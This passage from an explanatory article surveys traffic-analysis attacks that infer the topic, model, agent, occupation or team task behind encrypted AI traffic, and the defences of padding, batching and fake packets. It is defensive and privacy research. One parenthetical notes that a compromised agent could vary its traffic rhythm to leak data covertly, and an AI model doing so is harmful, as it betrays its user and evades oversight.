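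Cloudflare, which hosts models, responded by adding text of random length to each streamed message. Some other services already grouped several tokens into one message, probably to reduce screen updates rather than for security.

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether an observer could still detect a chosen topic. Theirs was the legality of money laundering.

1. A language model wrote 100 versions of the question, and the researchers sent each one 100 times to each of 28 hosted models.
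2. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, and varied the spacing in every prompt so that cached answers would not distort the timing.
3. They recorded the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted messages and trained classifiers to separate the topic from the rest. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

The score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of target conversations caught. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% on this mixture. The best classifier scored at least 97% on 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text gives the figure as above 98%, but its table lists only 13 models at 98% or more.) Google's Gemini models scored 82% to 84%, and Amazon's Nova models scored 71% and 78%.

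McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or did not reply. The measurements predate these defences, so they no longer describe those four companies' services.

### Which agent, and whose

Zhang and colleagues built AgentPrint to identify an agent from its encrypted traffic. They chose 50 popular customised versions of ChatGPT and collected 7,311 recordings of automated browser sessions with them. AgentPrint cuts each recording into 1,800 time slices, counts the packets and bytes in each direction, and passes the counts to a neural network. Its F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was 0.866, where 1 is perfect. Without the traffic to third-party sites that some agents trigger, the score was 0.824.

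Knowing which agents someone uses may reveal what they do for a living. Zhang and colleagues matched agents to the work activities of 923 occupations, sorted into 12 groups, and let the system name three groups for each user. For simulated users, the right group was among the three 73.9% of the time in the occupations most exposed to language models and 58.9% of the time across all occupations. Choosing three at random would succeed about 25% of the time.

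For 49 real people it was 69.1%, but that result came from the participants' stated preferences among agents, not from intercepted traffic. It is therefore stronger evidence for inferring someone's occupation from the agents they use than for the whole attack.

### Models and teams of agents

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested three kinds of identification with one method. For the first two, they sent 60 prompts to 10 models, 100 times each. For the third, teams of two to five agents worked on tasks such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts, either under a central planner or by messaging one another directly. The observer could see only the traffic between the agents and the model.

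| What the observer identifies | Candidates | Accuracy | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 10 | 95.7% | 10% |
| The type of request, from the response alone | 6 | 67.4% | 17% |
| The team's task, with a central planner | 10 | 86.0% | 10% |
| The team's task, with direct messages | 10 | 85.3% | 10% |

The paper's abstract gives higher figures (97.7%, 76.7% and up to 90.7%) than its detailed results, which the table uses.

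An observer can identify the model mainly from *bursts*, which are runs of packets in one direction. Burst measurements alone identified it 94.2% of the time. Two models with the same base model but different later training were still distinguishable, so the pattern depends on the whole deployed system, not just the underlying design.

A classifier identified a team's task from a single agent's traffic with 78.0% accuracy under a central planner and 66.5% when agents messaged each other directly. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier was trained on one arrangement and tested on the other. An observer who doesn't know how a team is organised would therefore do much worse than the table suggests.

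Although the paper has "Cloud LLM Services" in its title, the 10 models were downloaded copies. All the teams used one small model on the researchers' own server, and the recordings came from inside that machine. The experiment therefore leaves out a commercial service's padding and varying load, as well as real network delays.

### Closed lists and clean recordings

Most of these classifiers choose from a fixed list, so they give an answer even when the right one isn't on it. Zhang and colleagues also tested AgentPrint with agents outside its list, and its score fell only slightly, from 0.866 to 0.848. But the test covered only 166 such agents, in 428 recordings, while users had created 755,297 customised versions of ChatGPT by October 2024.

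The recordings were also unusually clean. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user talks to one agent at a time and does nothing else online, and they discarded short text-only conversations. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the observer knows where each interaction begins and ends. By contrast, Ana's laptop might be playing music and synchronising files while her agent works. An observer can filter out some of that traffic by address, unless Ana uses a virtual private network (VPN), which puts everything into one encrypted connection. VPN traffic often keeps recognisable patterns, though, and the VPN's operator can still see the separate connections.

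The ANT data come closest to Ana's situation, because the agents ran on the user's side and called their own tools. Li and colleagues recorded 3,114 runs and tested 13 existing methods of traffic analysis on them. The best method identified which of five broad types of task a run involved 72.7% of the time, and the worst 43.1%. Eight methods also classified individual actions into 47 groups, with 35.5% to 46.2% accuracy. The test was easier than real life in that each run had its own isolated network, but harder in that the classifiers could not see destination addresses.

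### When the target is rare

Li and colleagues tested whether the same methods could detect malicious runs. All 13 were more than 90% accurate, but the test set had 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones, so a program that called every run harmless would have scored 90.4%. One method with 92.3% accuracy found only 4 of the 20 malicious runs.

The problem grows as the target becomes rarer. Suppose an internet company monitors a million conversations, 100 of them about a forbidden topic. Its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

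| | On the topic | Not on the topic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier is 99% accurate, yet fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms is correct.

McDonald and Bar Or project that, with one target conversation per 10,000 others, an observer could reach 100% precision on 17 models by accepting that they will catch only 5% to 20% of the targets. But the projection rests on a small test. For several models the table gives a precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what a single false alarm among about 2,340 ordinary questions would produce. The 100% precision therefore seems to mean that there were no false alarms in a sample of that size.

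By the usual rule of thumb, zero false alarms in 2,340 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.13%, or 13 per 10,000. At that rate, a classifier that caught half of the targets could be right in only about 4% of its alarms. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading.

An observer who follows one person can be more certain by combining alarms. At the rates in the table, two alarms in two conversations raise the probability that the user is discussing the topic from 0.01% to 47%, and three in three raise it to 99%. This assumes that a user's conversations either all concern the topic or never do, and that errors are independent. Errors would not be fully independent, because someone who regularly asks similar harmless questions would keep triggering the same false alarm. Still, a long record of one person's traffic could be quite revealing, even though a single flagged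 conversation proves little.

### Padding, batching and inserted packets

McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences. The table shows their effect on GPT-4o mini, which they highlighted because it was easy to attack and hard to protect.

| Defence | Cost | Attack score without it | Attack score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Padding*: add text of random length to each message | More data; amount not reported | 97.5% | 92.9% |
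| *Batching*: send five tokens at a time | Text appears in jumps | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| *Inserted packets*: send fake messages at random times | Two to three times the traffic | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The padding figures come from real traffic on Microsoft's service, with padding off and on. The other two sets of figures come from altering recorded traffic. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably leaves no practical risk from current techniques, which is plausible given how many false alarms a search for a rare topic produces.

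Batching worked much better on most of the other models tested, where sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk. But Gemini 1.5 Flash already sent about 55 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 83.5% on it. Inserting packets lowered the score of the attack based on message sizes from 90.0% to 72.1% on Grok 3 mini, but did not lower it on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

*NetEcho* (2025), a study of recovering whole conversations from encrypted traffic, suggests that the protection from inserting fake packets depends heavily on how many are inserted. In one simulation, the attack still identified the topic about 94% of the time when fake packets equalled up to 20% of the real ones. Its accuracy dropped to 24% when they equalled 50%, and to 12% at 100%. An attacker who trained on traffic containing fake packets might regain some of that accuracy.

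Batching suits an agent better than a chatbot because the harness can't run a tool call until it has the complete request, so it loses little by waiting for the whole reply. Batching hides the token-by-token pattern but not the timing of the agent's steps. Pouryousef and colleagues removed every measurement of packet size, data volume and burst size, and could still identify a team's task 54.0% to 58.7% of the time from the timing and order of traffic. Padding alone would therefore not hide what agents are doing. Sending equal-sized packets at a constant rate would hide far more, but it uses a lot of bandwidth and slows the answers.

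### Why a file sandbox doesn't help

The observer never opens a file on Ana's computer, and the agent need not be compromised. Every file access can be one that Ana allowed, and the revealing traffic is the agent's ordinary conversation with a provider on the approved list. A proxy that checks host names lets this traffic through, as it should. Tighter file limits help only indirectly, by keeping material out of the conversation in the first place. (A compromised agent could also vary the rhythm on purpose to send data out.)

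Ana can turn off streaming if her harness allows it, and use a VPN on networks she doesn't trust. If even the topic of her work is confidential, running a model on her own machine is safer, as long as the agent doesn't search the web for that topic.
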